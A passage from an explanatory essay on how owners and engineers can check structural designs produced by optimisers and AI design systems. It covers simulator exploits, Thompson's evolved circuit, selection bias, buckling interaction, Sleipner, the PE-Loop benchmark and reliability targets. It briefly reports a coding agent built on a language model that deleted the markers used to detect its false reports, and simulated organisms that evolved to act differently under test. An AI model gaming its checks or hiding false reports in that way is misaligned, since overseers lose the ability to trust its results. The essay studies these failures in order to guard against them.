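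A case with simulated soft robots is closer to structural design. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. This led the search to robots with very few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them back out, and the energy added by the push made the robots drift along. Physics engines for structures also use coarser approximations to save time, so an optimiser that controls a structure's shape may also be able to control how accurately the engine simulates it.

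Lehman and colleagues picked the most striking stories, so an owner can't use their collection to estimate how often such things happen. But the problem persists with newer methods. The self-modifying coding agent, which used a language model, deleted the markers for detecting its false reports in 2025.

Suppose the physics engine used for the footbridge treats every welded joint as perfectly rigid. The optimiser would tend to favour layouts with many short members, since each extra joint adds stiffness that exists only in the program. Real joints flex slightly, so the finished bridge would sag more than the calculated 136 millimetres.

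Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good and came too soon. An assessor can often check such a suspicion by hand. The crowd on the illustrative bridge weighs 600 kilonewtons and the 35 tonnes of steel weigh another 343, so the two supports together must push up with 943 kilonewtons. If the engine's total is lower, some of the load is missing from the calculation, as it was on the carrier. This check takes a few minutes, but it catches only errors that upset the balance of forces, so it would miss the rigid joints.

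Looking at the drawing also helps. In one project, a program inferred the rock layers under a site from the echoes of explosions. Its best answers scored very highly, but an expert said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them.

A suspicious result can still be right. Babak Hodjat's team obtained a solution to a signal-switching problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. Expecting to find a bug, they tested it on every possible case, and it passed them all. Engineers can't test a bridge design in every possible case, so an odd layout calls for a longer check rather than automatic rejection.

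The usual remedy is to correct the specification or the simulator and search again. This takes time, and correcting one error may reveal another. When a program looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point, the physicists corrected their energy model. The next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A town could instead restrict the search to joints, sizes and shapes for which engineers have compared the simulator's results with real structures. This would rule out some light layouts, possibly including good ones, but avoid many rounds of correction.

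Software that controls machines needs a further precaution because it can behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant separately and removing the fast ones. He used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they encountered those inputs. When he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped up reproduction only some of the time, so some passed the test. He succeeded only when he tracked reproduction rates during the run itself. Crane software that behaves well in a standard trial may also behave differently on site, so assessors would need to check records from real lifts.

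### Dependence on physics that nobody modelled

Testing real objects avoids the errors of a simulator, but a design can come to depend on incidental conditions at the test site. The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). He used a reconfigurable chip, an array of small cells whose functions and connections software can set. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. It could use 100 cells, with no clock or other components, even though each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second and the tones' cycles last about 100,000 times longer.

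Each generation had 50 candidate circuits. Thompson's computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and zero for the other, and Thompson could see no fault in the output on an oscilloscope.

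Thompson then held constant the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming the circuit, and found that it needed only 32. Some of these 32 had no connected path to the output and would have looked useless on a circuit diagram, but holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

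The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the temperature range of the search, which spanned about 10 °C, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Newer chips also differ from one another. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and it ran at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6 percent.

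In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors. Early attempts had failed because random circuits almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded any strong output. Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that the test lasted.

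A design-and-build system faces a similar risk if it tunes its machines through trials. Its welding robot might settle on a current and speed that suit one workshop in summer and one batch of steel. Every test weld would pass, but the welds might get worse after the robot moved to the bridge.

An assessor can look for this by changing something that should make no difference. When Layzell replaced the transistors in a working oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. Unplugging the oscilloscope that was measuring them made some circuits fail, and disconnecting a soldering iron on a nearby bench stopped others. For the welding robot, the equivalent changes would be using a second robot of the same model, using steel from another supplier and welding on a cold morning.

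Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, each at a different temperature and supply voltage. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He warned that the method might still fail, because nobody can cover every combination of conditions. Ten welding robots cost much more than ten chips, and testing one robot under ten sets of conditions takes ten times as long. A supplier may therefore prefer to save money by varying the conditions only for the last few candidates, but it may then find that none of them passes.

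### Testing a design that nobody can explain

In December 2024, engineers at Princeton University published a deep-learning program's designs for radio-frequency chips, which people could not easily explain. An engineer can still test such a chip at every frequency and temperature at which it will be used, repeat the tests on many copies and throw away the bad ones.

A town builds only one bridge and will not test it to destruction, but the bridge must survive decades of corrosion, heat and the occasional lorry hitting a support. A test gives direct evidence only about the conditions tested, so engineers need some understanding of the structure to predict how it will behave in other conditions. Göpfert and colleagues include explainable design among their principles for safer automated product development.

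On the other hand, a steel frame is much easier to analyse than Thompson's circuit, because engineers can calculate the force in each member from the drawings, however strange the layout looks. It does little harm if they cannot explain why the optimiser chose a layout, as long as they can trace how it carries the crowd's weight to the ground. If they cannot trace the load, the town should ask for a simpler layout and pay for the extra steel.

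A partial explanation may also be enough to settle a particular worry. Engineers who later analysed Thompson's circuit never fully explained how it measured time, but they found that the high part of every input wave returned the whole circuit to the same stable state. The circuit was therefore very unlikely to drift into new behaviour after months of normal use, which no short test could have shown.

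### Why a test overrates the best of many candidates

A test can mislead even if no design exploits a gap or depends on its surroundings, because one design will rank first whether or not any of them works. In the first generation of Thompson's experiment, all 50 circuits were random and none could do the task. The top-ranked circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the tone, and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise.

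The size of this effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Let a layout's calculated strength be

X = s + e,

where s is its true strength and e the error of the simulation, both as percentages of the average true strength. For a layout picked at random, the error averages zero. It does not average zero for the winner, because a large positive error helps a layout to win.

Suppose first that N footbridge layouts are equally strong and that their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The winner is then simply the layout with the largest error. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error lies below x standard deviations, the chance that all N do is Φ(x)^N. The average value of the largest error, in standard deviations, is therefore

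m = ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. For 10,000 layouts, m is 3.85. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the simulation overrates the winner by an average of 3.85 × 5, or about 19 percent.

The apparent surplus becomes dangerous when somebody uses it. If the optimiser trims the winning design until its calculated strength exactly meets the requirement, and the error stays the same, the true strength is 1/1.19, or about 84 percent, of what the bridge needs.

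True strengths usually differ, and selection then does some good. If they have a standard deviation of τ and the errors one of σ, the average overrating of the winner is

mσ² / √(σ² + τ²).

The illustrative figures below all use errors of σ = 5 percent.

| Number of layouts | m | Overrating if equally strong | If true strengths vary by 5% | If true strengths vary by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
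| 10,000 | 3.85 | 19.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 24.3% | 17.2% | 10.9% |

The number of candidates matters less than the spread of their true strengths. Going from 10,000 layouts to a million adds only about five percentage points in the worst column. With 10,000 layouts and a spread of 10 percent, the winner scores 43 percent above the average, and 34 of those points reflect real strength. But late in a search the remaining candidates tend to be nearly equal, so the optimiser's choice depends mostly on errors in their scores.

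Similar layouts will share some of their error. If a fraction ρ of the error variance is common to all the layouts, the overrating of equally strong layouts falls to mσ√(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 layouts, it is about 10 percent instead of 19. But the common error remains, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percent, and comparing the layouts with one another cannot reveal it. For example, if the engine overstates the stiffness of the ground, it may overrate every candidate.

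The bell curve probably also understates how large the errors can be. A fault like the one in Feldt's simulator might produce an enormous error for one design in a million. A search through a hundred designs would almost certainly miss that design, but a search through several million would probably find it and select it.

To check whether selection has inflated the winning layout's score, the assessor needs a second program that makes different approximations, because the original program would repeat the same error on the same layout. The assessor should use the second program to rescore the winner and some layouts chosen at random. If the winner's score falls by much more than the other scores, selection has inflated it.

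The second score also corrects the overestimate. If the second program's errors are independent of the first's, they average zero for the winner, and the check takes only one more calculation. A smaller overestimate returns if the assessor rescores 20 finalists and picks the best again. If the second program has errors of 2 percent, the best of 20 equally strong finalists will still look about 4 percent (1.87 × 2) too strong. The alternative is to add enough steel to cover the whole 19 percent. If weight rises in proportion to strength, this adds nearly 7 tonnes to a 35-tonne bridge, so the extra calculations are almost certainly cheaper.

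### Small imperfections in an optimised structure

A slender steel member under compression can suddenly bow sideways, which engineers call buckling. A structure can usually buckle in several ways, or modes, each with its own critical load. For example, a whole column may bow, or one thin part of it may crumple first. An optimiser that removes spare material tends to bring these loads closer together, because any part that would buckle at a higher load than the rest looks heavier than necessary.

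Structural engineers have known for decades that interaction between buckling modes is dangerous. *Mode Interaction in Structures* describes an early case, in which van der Neut studied a column that could bow as a whole or buckle in its thin flanges. The column remains stable if only the flanges buckle, and bowing alone does not make it lose strength. But together the two modes made it sensitive to small imperfections when their critical loads had certain ratios. J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt later developed a theory for modes whose critical loads coincide.

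A simplified calculation shows how much strength the interaction can cost. Suppose that one support of the footbridge is a column with two slender steel legs 400 millimetres apart, joined by ties. All the figures are illustrative. If the column were perfectly straight, it would bow as a whole at a load P_E, and its legs would buckle between the ties at a total load P_L. Real columns are never quite straight. Under a load P, an initial bow δ₀ grows to δ₀ / (1 − P/P_E), and this shifts load onto the leg on the inside of the curve. With the legs a distance h apart, that leg buckles when

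P/2 + Pδ₀ / [h(1 − P/P_E)] = P_L/2.

If the optimiser has made P_L equal to P_E, this simplifies to

(1 − p)² = 2pδ₀/h,

where p is the load at failure as a share of P_E. An initial bow of only 2 millimetres gives p = 0.905, so the column has lost 9.5 percent of its strength. A bow of 8 millimetres costs 18 percent. The loss grows roughly with the square root of the bow, which means that the first millimetre or two do the most damage.

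If the ties are closer together, so that the legs would buckle between them only at 1.4 times P_E, the same two bows reduce the column's strength by 2.3 and 7.7 percent. A test that assumes straight steel gives both columns the same strength, P_E, and the optimiser chooses the one with fewer ties because it is lighter.

Real structures also fail in this way. A lattice dome in Bucharest collapsed at an estimated 40 percent of the load that theory predicted for a perfect dome. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico, Hunt and colleagues compressed five optimised aluminium panels until they collapsed. They had designed the panels, in three different shapes, with a program based on the theory of perfect structures. In all five, the final failure showed significant interaction between buckling modes. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Buckling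 strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections* that the steel tubes that support wind turbines have many nearly coincident modes, and that manufacturing defects make their strength highly variable.

According to *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025), adding a buckling limit to the brief affects the load at which an optimised structure buckles but does not control how sensitive the structure is to imperfections. The paper also warns that designing for the greatest stiffness or the lowest stress often produces slender members that reach their critical loads at the same time.

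An assessor can easily find the warning sign by asking for the several lowest critical loads. If two or more are nearly equal, the modes may interact. *Topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2026) gives an example in which the critical loads at the optimum differed by about 0.015 percent. It also describes a way to identify "fake coalescence", where the optimiser's method makes the loads seem to coincide when they do not at the best design. This distinction helps somebody trying to find the exact optimum, but an assessor should be cautious in either case, because modes can interact even when their loads are only close.

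The most direct remedy is to keep the critical loads apart. In the illustrative column, the load at which a leg buckles is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between ties, so raising it by 40 percent takes about 18 percent more ties and no extra steel in the legs. Adding these ties also works better than fabricating more accurately. With an 8-millimetre bow, the extra ties reduce the loss from 18 percent to 7.7 percent, while cutting the bow to 2 millimetres without adding ties reduces it to 9.5 percent.

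Engineers can also include imperfections in the design calculation. In *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, Lillico, Butler and colleagues allowed for an initial bow and designed the panel to keep a reserve of strength after its skin first buckled. *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* goes further by limiting the quantities that describe how a structure behaves just after it buckles, which reduced the sensitivity to imperfections. These methods require more calculation, which is a small burden for one bridge but a larger one when repeated for every candidate in a search of 10,000.

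Another method uses very little material. *Performance Enhancement of Slender Structures* (2024) describes deliberate changes of shape, often minor, that steer a structure towards a safer way of buckling. The machines must then reproduce the altered shape accurately, and somebody has to measure the finished column to confirm that they did.

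## Checking a design before it is built

Before machines build from a design, assessors should check five things in order: whether the requirements are complete, whether the calculation is right, whether the calculated model matches the real structure, whether the design passes held-out checks (tests not used to optimise it), and whether the machines can build it. The order matters because passing a later check means little if the design has failed an earlier one.

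### Completing the requirements

The illustrative footbridge bounced because its brief left out vibration. Software can find some such gaps. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, gave their design system 33 awkward requests. Some were vague or contradictory, some lacked key dimensions, and in some the user cancelled. The system mishandled three. After Luo and colleagues fixed the causes, it handled all 33, though new requests would have tested the fixes better. The system also draws the structure and asks the user to confirm it before calculating, because a language model may mistake the span for the total length.

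These precautions help only with details that are already on the system's list, so it would not request details about vibration unless somebody had listed it. Structural codes are the obvious source for such a list, and *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) organises 86 of them so that every limit its system applies has a clause number. However, the system's constructability check contains only one rule, on beam depth. It omits a minimum column size because the codes differ in how they define the required earthquake grade, and a limit on column compression because the software did not report the forces in members. An assessor should therefore ask a supplier which clauses a system does not check, as well as which it does.

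### Scoring a design by its worst margin

With the list complete, the assessor needs a common scale for comparing results with limits. Jiang and colleagues define the margin of a design θ on requirement j as

ρ_j(θ) = s_j × (lim_j − q_j(θ)) / |lim_j|,

where q_j is the calculated quantity and lim_j the limit. The sign s_j is +1 if the limit is a maximum and −1 if it is a minimum. The design's overall score is its worst margin,

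V(θ) = min_j ρ_j(θ),

and the design passes only if V is zero or more. Because the rule takes the minimum and not the average, a very stiff deck cannot make up for a weak joint.

Suppose the town now adds a requirement that the footbridge's natural frequency be at least 5 vibrations per second (5 hertz), well above walking pace. The system returns a new layout weighing 36 tonnes. The physics engine gives a sag of 130 millimetres, where the limit is still 160, and a frequency of 4.6 hertz. All these figures are illustrative. The margins are

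sag: (160 − 130) / 160 = +0.19

frequency: −(5 − 4.6) / 5 = −0.08.

V is therefore −0.08, and the town rejects the design, which appears to fall only slightly short. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so 18 percent more stiffness at the same weight would seem to be enough to pass.

A hand calculation shows that the design falls much further short than the engine's result suggests. If the span rests freely on its two ends, a sag of 130 millimetres under the crowd implies a bending stiffness of about 3.85 × 10⁹ newton square metres. The mass is 36 tonnes over 40 metres, or 900 kilograms per metre. With these values, the formula used for the first layout gives a natural frequency of 2.03 hertz. The engine's figure is 2.27 times as high, which is the ratio between the natural frequencies of a beam with both ends clamped and one whose ends can rotate. Whoever set up the vibration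 run had clamped the ends. The true margin is −0.59, and the bridge would need about six times the stiffness, or a different form.

The town made the right decision only by luck. If it had required 4.5 hertz, a bridge that bounces underfoot would have passed the faulty model's check.

### Errors in the mesh and in the model

Clamping the wrong ends is a modelling error, so the program solves the wrong problem, but a program can also solve the right problem inaccurately. Most physics engines divide a structure into a mesh of small pieces, called finite elements, and approximate the stresses in each one. Where stress changes sharply, large elements smooth out the peak. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, explains that with common types of element the forces inside the model balance only approximately, and that engineers make the mesh finer to reduce the imbalance.

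Refinement also shows how large the error is. Suppose the calculated stress beside one joint of the footbridge is 180 megapascals with 80-millimetre elements, 210 with 40-millimetre elements and 225 with 20-millimetre elements. The increases are 30 and then 15. If they keep halving, the rest will add another 15, so the calculated stress will approach 240. With a limit of 220, the coarse mesh gives a margin of +0.18, but the true margin is −0.09. If the increases do not shrink, the model probably contains a perfectly sharp corner, and the engineer has to model the real shape of the weld.

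Designers made errors of both sorts in the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes the base as 110 metres high and made up of 24 hollow cells. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular shafts, called tricells, which filled with water once their tops were submerged. On 23 August 1991, while crews were lowering the base into a fjord so that the deck could float over it, a tricell wall failed under about 65 metres of water. The pumps could not keep up with the incoming water, and the base sank and imploded. The total loss was about $700 million.

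The wall needed to withstand 105 metres, the 70 metres it had to resist safely times a safety factor of 1.5. The computer model of the whole base underestimated the shear at the ends of the wall, the force that tends to slide one part of the wall past the next. An extract from a report by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF puts the shortfall at 47 percent and attributes it to an inaccurate finite element approximation. The designers also overestimated the wall's strength. They used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that overstated how much compression strengthened the wall, and it predicted failure only at 120 metres. If that prediction assumes the correct shear, a perfect finite element mesh would not have prevented the failure, because the wall would still have appeared to exceed the required 105 metres.

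*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also names two errors, but describes the second as poor detailing of the reinforcement. The two accounts are compatible. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the steel ties through its thickness had extended higher, or if certain bars had been half a metre longer. The wall would then have survived the operation, though without the required safety factor.

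The way the checks failed together matters most for automated design. The software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It left out the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the force on them and overestimated their strength. The formal quality assurance missed them too. An engineer reviewing a design-and-build system's work could easily miss a flaw in the same way by checking only the results that the system marks as critical, so engineers should themselves choose some of the places to check.

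For the replacement base, the designers went back to the kind of hand calculations they had used 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were available, they had designed the whole structure and contractors had built most of it. Simple calculations can evidently be very useful even for a complicated structure.

The Ship Structure Committee's *Guideline for Evaluation of Finite Elements and Results* provides checklists for reviewing finite element models. It warns that finite element programs have become so easy to use that people with little design experience can make basic mistakes with them. A language model that sets up the analysis from a written request makes these programs even easier to use.

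### Giving the verdict to a physics engine

Jiang and colleagues use a physics engine to decide whether a design is acceptable. Their system, PE-Loop, designs concrete buildings from text, sketches or photographs. A language model chooses the starting layout, then an ordinary search algorithm looks for the smallest column size that keeps the building within every limit. The search covers 45 sizes, from 0.30 to 2.50 metres, and halves the range at each step, so a round takes at most nine runs of the engine. If even the largest column fails, the system tells the language model which limits the building broke, and the model proposes one change, such as an extra wall. The system is allowed 15 engine runs and three such changes. If it still has no passing design, it reports failure.

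During the search, the engine also rejects any model whose forces do not balance, before it compares the design with any code limit. After the search, the engine runs two held-out checks, which calculate the design's response to a recorded earthquake and to a series of gusts. A last check applies the rule on beam depth.

To test PE-Loop, Jiang and colleagues assembled VB-Bench, which contains 3,577 building instances covered by six families of structural codes. Their main comparison used 130 buildings that needed a layout change, not just thicker columns. PE-Loop attempted each building three times with each of four language models. The table gives the share of all attempts that passed each check.

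| Language model | Checks used in the search | Held-out earthquake | Held-out wind | Beam rule | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4% | 58.2% | 68.7% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1% | 61.5% | 71.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% |

The earthquake and wind results hardly depend on the language model, which supports the idea that the reliability comes from the engine. Four general-purpose coding agents could call the same engine but decided for themselves when to stop, and their results varied much more between models. OpenAI's Codex, for example, passed the checks used in the search in 83 percent of attempts with one model and 14 percent with another. With three of the four models, PE-Loop had the highest share of attempts that passed every check. With the fourth,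 GLM 5.2 Fast, an agent called Openclaw did slightly better, at 30.5 percent, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The systems fully succeeded in only 24 to 36 percent of attempts, which is a poor result if their designs might go straight to construction. Jiang and colleagues scored the cases that best separated the systems, so these rates don't apply to ordinary buildings. Where thicker columns were enough, all the systems passed the search's own checks about 94 to 98 percent of the time, but none solved any of the 20 buildings taller than 250 metres.

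The beam rule caused the largest loss. It requires the clear distance between columns to be at least four times the beam's depth. PE-Loop's building template makes beams deeper as columns get thicker, and thicker columns also leave less space between them. With columns 6 metres apart, the standard beam breaks the rule once the columns are more than 1.43 metres thick. PE-Loop tends to return thick columns because it enlarges them first and changes the layout only if the largest size fails.

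When Jiang and colleagues built the rule into one language model's search, the share of designs passing the search's own checks fell from 91 to 62 percent, because many designs had passed only by breaking the rule. The share passing every check rose from 36 to 45 percent, and the average design used 10 percent less concrete. Among designs that passed the search's own checks, the share that also passed the earthquake check rose from 67 to 84 percent. Adding the rule clearly helped, but all the new designs satisfy it by construction, so checking them against it can no longer reveal unexpected faults.

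The beam rule also covers very little of what makes a design buildable. Suppose the crane for the footbridge can lift 40 tonnes at the necessary reach. The 36-tonne span then has a margin of (40 − 36) / 40 = +0.10. If the slings and lifting beam weigh 5 tonnes, the margin falls to −0.03, and the crane can't safely lift the span in one piece. The assessor would also need to know whether the welding robot can reach every joint.

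### Replacing the engine with a language model

Jiang and colleagues then had a language model judge the designs, keeping the rest of PE-Loop the same, and ran this version three times on each of 60 of the buildings. The model was given the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, but no results from the engine. It accepted 89 of the 180 designs, and 52 of those (58 percent) failed the engine's check. A stronger language model accepted 72, of which 41 (57 percent) failed.

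When the engine decided which designs to accept, none of them failed the final check, but none could have, because the same engine ran that check. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the language model both replaced the engine in deciding and had no calculated forces or movements to work from. A person would probably do badly under those conditions too. The experiment is strong evidence against accepting a structure based only on a language model's assessment. It does not show how often a language model would err if it could read the engine's results, which is how a supplier would more likely use one.

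Argument is unlikely to change a physics engine's results, but those results can still be wrong. PE-Loop's held-out checks use new loads but the same physical model as the search, so an error in that model would affect both. The checks also model the structure as springing back fully after loading, and apply shaking in only one direction. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the shared model and plan to add an independent solver. They say their certificate shows compliance with the listed clauses, not that a building is safe.

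PE-Loop was also compared with searches that used no language model, on 59 easier buildings. Exhaustive search found passing designs as often as PE-Loop did, but only 19 to 31 percent of the designs from these searches passed the held-out wind check, compared with 72 percent of PE-Loop's. PE-Loop used about 6 percent more concrete, which may explain part of the difference. A town that rewards its system only for saving steel should expect designs with less reserve strength against loads the search did not test.

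Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with smaller structures. Their 44 cases were beams, trusses and frames of two to four storeys. When a design breaks a limit, their program sends the language model the size and direction of the change needed, and the model revises the design, up to ten times. This raised the share of runs that complied with the code from 56.8 to 98.6 percent. Without this feedback, a team of five agents did only as well as a single prompt.

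The 98.6 percent corresponds to the first column of results in the table above, because Luo and colleagues judged the finished designs by the same limits that had guided the repairs and did not add held-out loads. The repaired designs used about 6 percent less material, but their average minimum safety factor fell from 10.4 to 6.7. That is still generous, but the drop shows that the loop reduced safety margins it had not been instructed to preserve.

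Luo and colleagues' system cannot change a structure's layout. The six or so runs that failed were all on frames that resizing the members could not fix. The system marked these runs as failures and left the decision to an engineer, which an owner should insist on. PE-Loop can change the layout, so it can attempt harder buildings, but assessors then have more kinds of design to understand.

### Independent solvers and physical tests

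An independent solver is a second program, written by other people, that analyses the same design. It can expose programming errors. It can also expose mistakes in the mesh or the supports, but only if its users build their model from the drawings. If they import the first model's file, they will copy its mistakes, such as the clamped ends of the footbridge.

Luo and colleagues test their engine on ten standard structures before they allow any change to it. Its results must be within 1 percent of the textbook solution for simple beams, and within 2 or 3 percent of results from ANSYS, a commercial program, for more complicated structures. This routine is useful for a system that is updated regularly, although agreement on small, flat frames is weak evidence that the engine would be accurate for a twisted bridge.

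Two solvers can also agree because they share a wrong assumption. If two teams had checked the Sleipner wall with separate programs that both used the 1977 formula, both would have found it strong enough. Collins and colleagues got a better answer because their program used a different theory, which researchers in Toronto had developed from laboratory experiments on reinforced concrete. The program predicted failure at 62 metres of water, close to the actual 65.

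A physical test can reveal effects that no program includes. After the accident, engineers loaded a tricell specimen until it failed. For the footbridge, the fabricator could weld a few full-size joints and pull them apart to check whether the robot's welds are as strong as the calculation assumes. Once the span is up, somebody could measure its natural frequency in an afternoon and would find about 2 hertz, not 4.6, but by then the town has paid for the bridge. Tests on parts are affordable before construction, but they do not show how the parts share the load in the finished structure.

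### What a proof can establish

A stricter proposal is to let AI systems build only what has been proved safe. Even an untrusted AI system could supply the proof, because a small, well-understood program can check each step. This would avoid much of the difficulty of predicting what the system will do.

Proof can also cover more than testing. A crowd can stand on the footbridge in endlessly many ways, and no series of tests could try them all. But if the steel behaves elastically, the sag in the middle is

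δ = ∫ w(x) G(x) dx,

where w(x) is the load per metre at position x, and G(x) is the sag that a unit load at x causes in the middle. On a span with two simple supports, G is never negative, so taking people off any part of the deck can't increase the sag. The full crowd of 15 kilonewtons per metre is therefore the worst case. One calculation, giving 130 millimetres, covers every lighter crowd however it is arranged.

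The usual objection is that such a proof covers a model, not the ground the bridge stands on. In PE-Loop, for example, Jiang and colleagues prove that every design returned as passing satisfies the checks used in the search, even if their assumption that thicker columns always help is false. The proof is sound because the program tests each design again before returning it. Yet roughly a quarter to a third of those designs failed an earthquake check that was held out of the search and that the proof did not cover.

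A proof that a footbridge's piles will hold may assume a certain soil strength, but no proof can show that the soil between boreholes has that strength. Suppose each support stands on a square of ground 4 metres by 4, and the builders drill one borehole 150 millimetres across at each. The boreholes then sample about a thousandth of the area.

People who favour proofs can reply that the proof may assume very poor soil, and that machines can measure the resistance of every pile as they drive it. This is a good use of proof, because the builders then know exactly what to measure. Somebody still has to argue from the measurements that the assumptions hold. Because that argument is not a proof, the town could not build on soil at all if it insisted on proof of everything.

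Proof is more promising for control software, where the rules are exact. Engineers might prove that no sequence of commands can make a crane's program move the load over a lane that is open to traffic. The proof would hold only if the sensors and brakes work, so the crane should also have a mechanical stop.

### Why testing alone cannot suffice

An owner who distrusts calculations might prefer to judge a design-and-build system by its record. Structural codes aim at failure rates so low that no record could confirm them in time. They express the target as a reliability index β, which JCSS's *Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, defines as

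β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f),

where P_f is the probability of failure and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. EN 1990, the European standard that sets the basis of structural design, has a target of 3.8 over 50 years for structures whose failure would have medium consequences. The corresponding probability is Φ(−3.8), or about 7 in 100,000.

Suppose that the system's structures fail independently, each with probability p. The chance that none of n structures fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is no higher than the target, the owner needs a run of successes that would have had at most a 5 percent chance if p were higher, so

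n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

| Consequences of failure | Target β over 50 years | Failure probability | Structures needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 48 in 100,000 | 6,200 |
| Medium | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | 41,000 |
| High | 4.3 | 0.9 in 100,000 | 351,000 |

For the medium class, about 41,000 structures would have to stand for 50 years each without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 66,000. All of them would have to come from the same version of the system, because changing the system could change the probability of failure.

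A physics engine could simulate 41,000 bridges quickly, but this would show only that few of them fail in the simulation. If the engine wrongly treats the ends of one span as clamped, it may make the same mistake in all the others.

### What codes rely on instead

Codes avoid the problem by dividing it into parts that people can measure. Laboratories can break thousands of steel samples, and surveys can record how heavily people load floors and bridges. Engineers then calculate how likely it is that an unusually weak structure meets an unusually heavy load. If strength R and load effect S are independent and normally distributed, with means μ and standard deviations σ,

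β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²).

For example, if the load effect averages 1 and varies by 20 percent, and the strength varies by 10 percent, the average strength must be 2.10 to reach β = 3.8. This method's weakness is that it extrapolates from measurements of common events to very rare ones, and the answer depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions.

It also assumes that the calculated average is right. When an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 similar layouts, it can overstate that layout's strength by 19 percent. The true average would then be 1.77 and β would fall to 2.87, giving a failure probability of about 2 in 1,000, or 28 times the target.

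Most designers never calculate β. According to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*, a summary from the Italian standards body, the new version of EN 1990 relies mainly on partial factors, which increase the loads and reduce the strengths used in a calculation. With factors of 1.35 on the footbridge's own weight and 1.5 on the crowd, the designer would allow for

1.35 × 353 + 1.5 × 600 ≈ 1,377 kilonewtons,

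although the actual total is 953. The committee that writes the code chooses the factors so that ordinary designs come out near the target. Ground engineers made the same change later in their field's history. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, JRC, describes how they moved from experience and a single overall safety factor to separate factors for loads and soil strength.

A design code that applies the same safety factors to different structures cannot make them all equally reliable. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* examined a large set of design situations and found that average reliability was generally above the target, but results varied widely and a significant share fell below it. JRC's comparison of the national versions of the rules in 20 European countries also found some cases below the target. An optimiser that trims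 every member until it just satisfies the code will tend to find the situations where the code's requirements are weakest.

The targets also leave out human error. JCSS's *Target Reliability* explains that they apply to structures as designed, not as built. So a figure of 7 in 100,000 does not include the chance that somebody clamps the wrong ends of a model or uses a poor formula for shear. Codes deal with such mistakes through measures such as review by people other than the designers and inspection during construction. They also require robustness, which according to JRC means that an explosion, an impact or a human error should not cause damage out of proportion to the original event. For the footbridge, the designer might show that the span stays up after any one member breaks. This takes some extra steel, but it protects people from errors that nobody has thought of, including errors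 by an AI system.

Finally, codes draw on long experience with familiar kinds of structure. The formula that failed at Sleipner came from a published code, but designers had applied it to an unusual wall under extreme pressure. An open-ended search could easily produce layouts that are just as far from the structures the rules were written for. Compliance with the code is strong evidence that an ordinary truss is safe, but if a design takes a form that nobody has built before, the town should either choose the truss instead or also require tests of the load-bearing parts and an independent analysis based on a different theory.

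## What human engineers must decide and check

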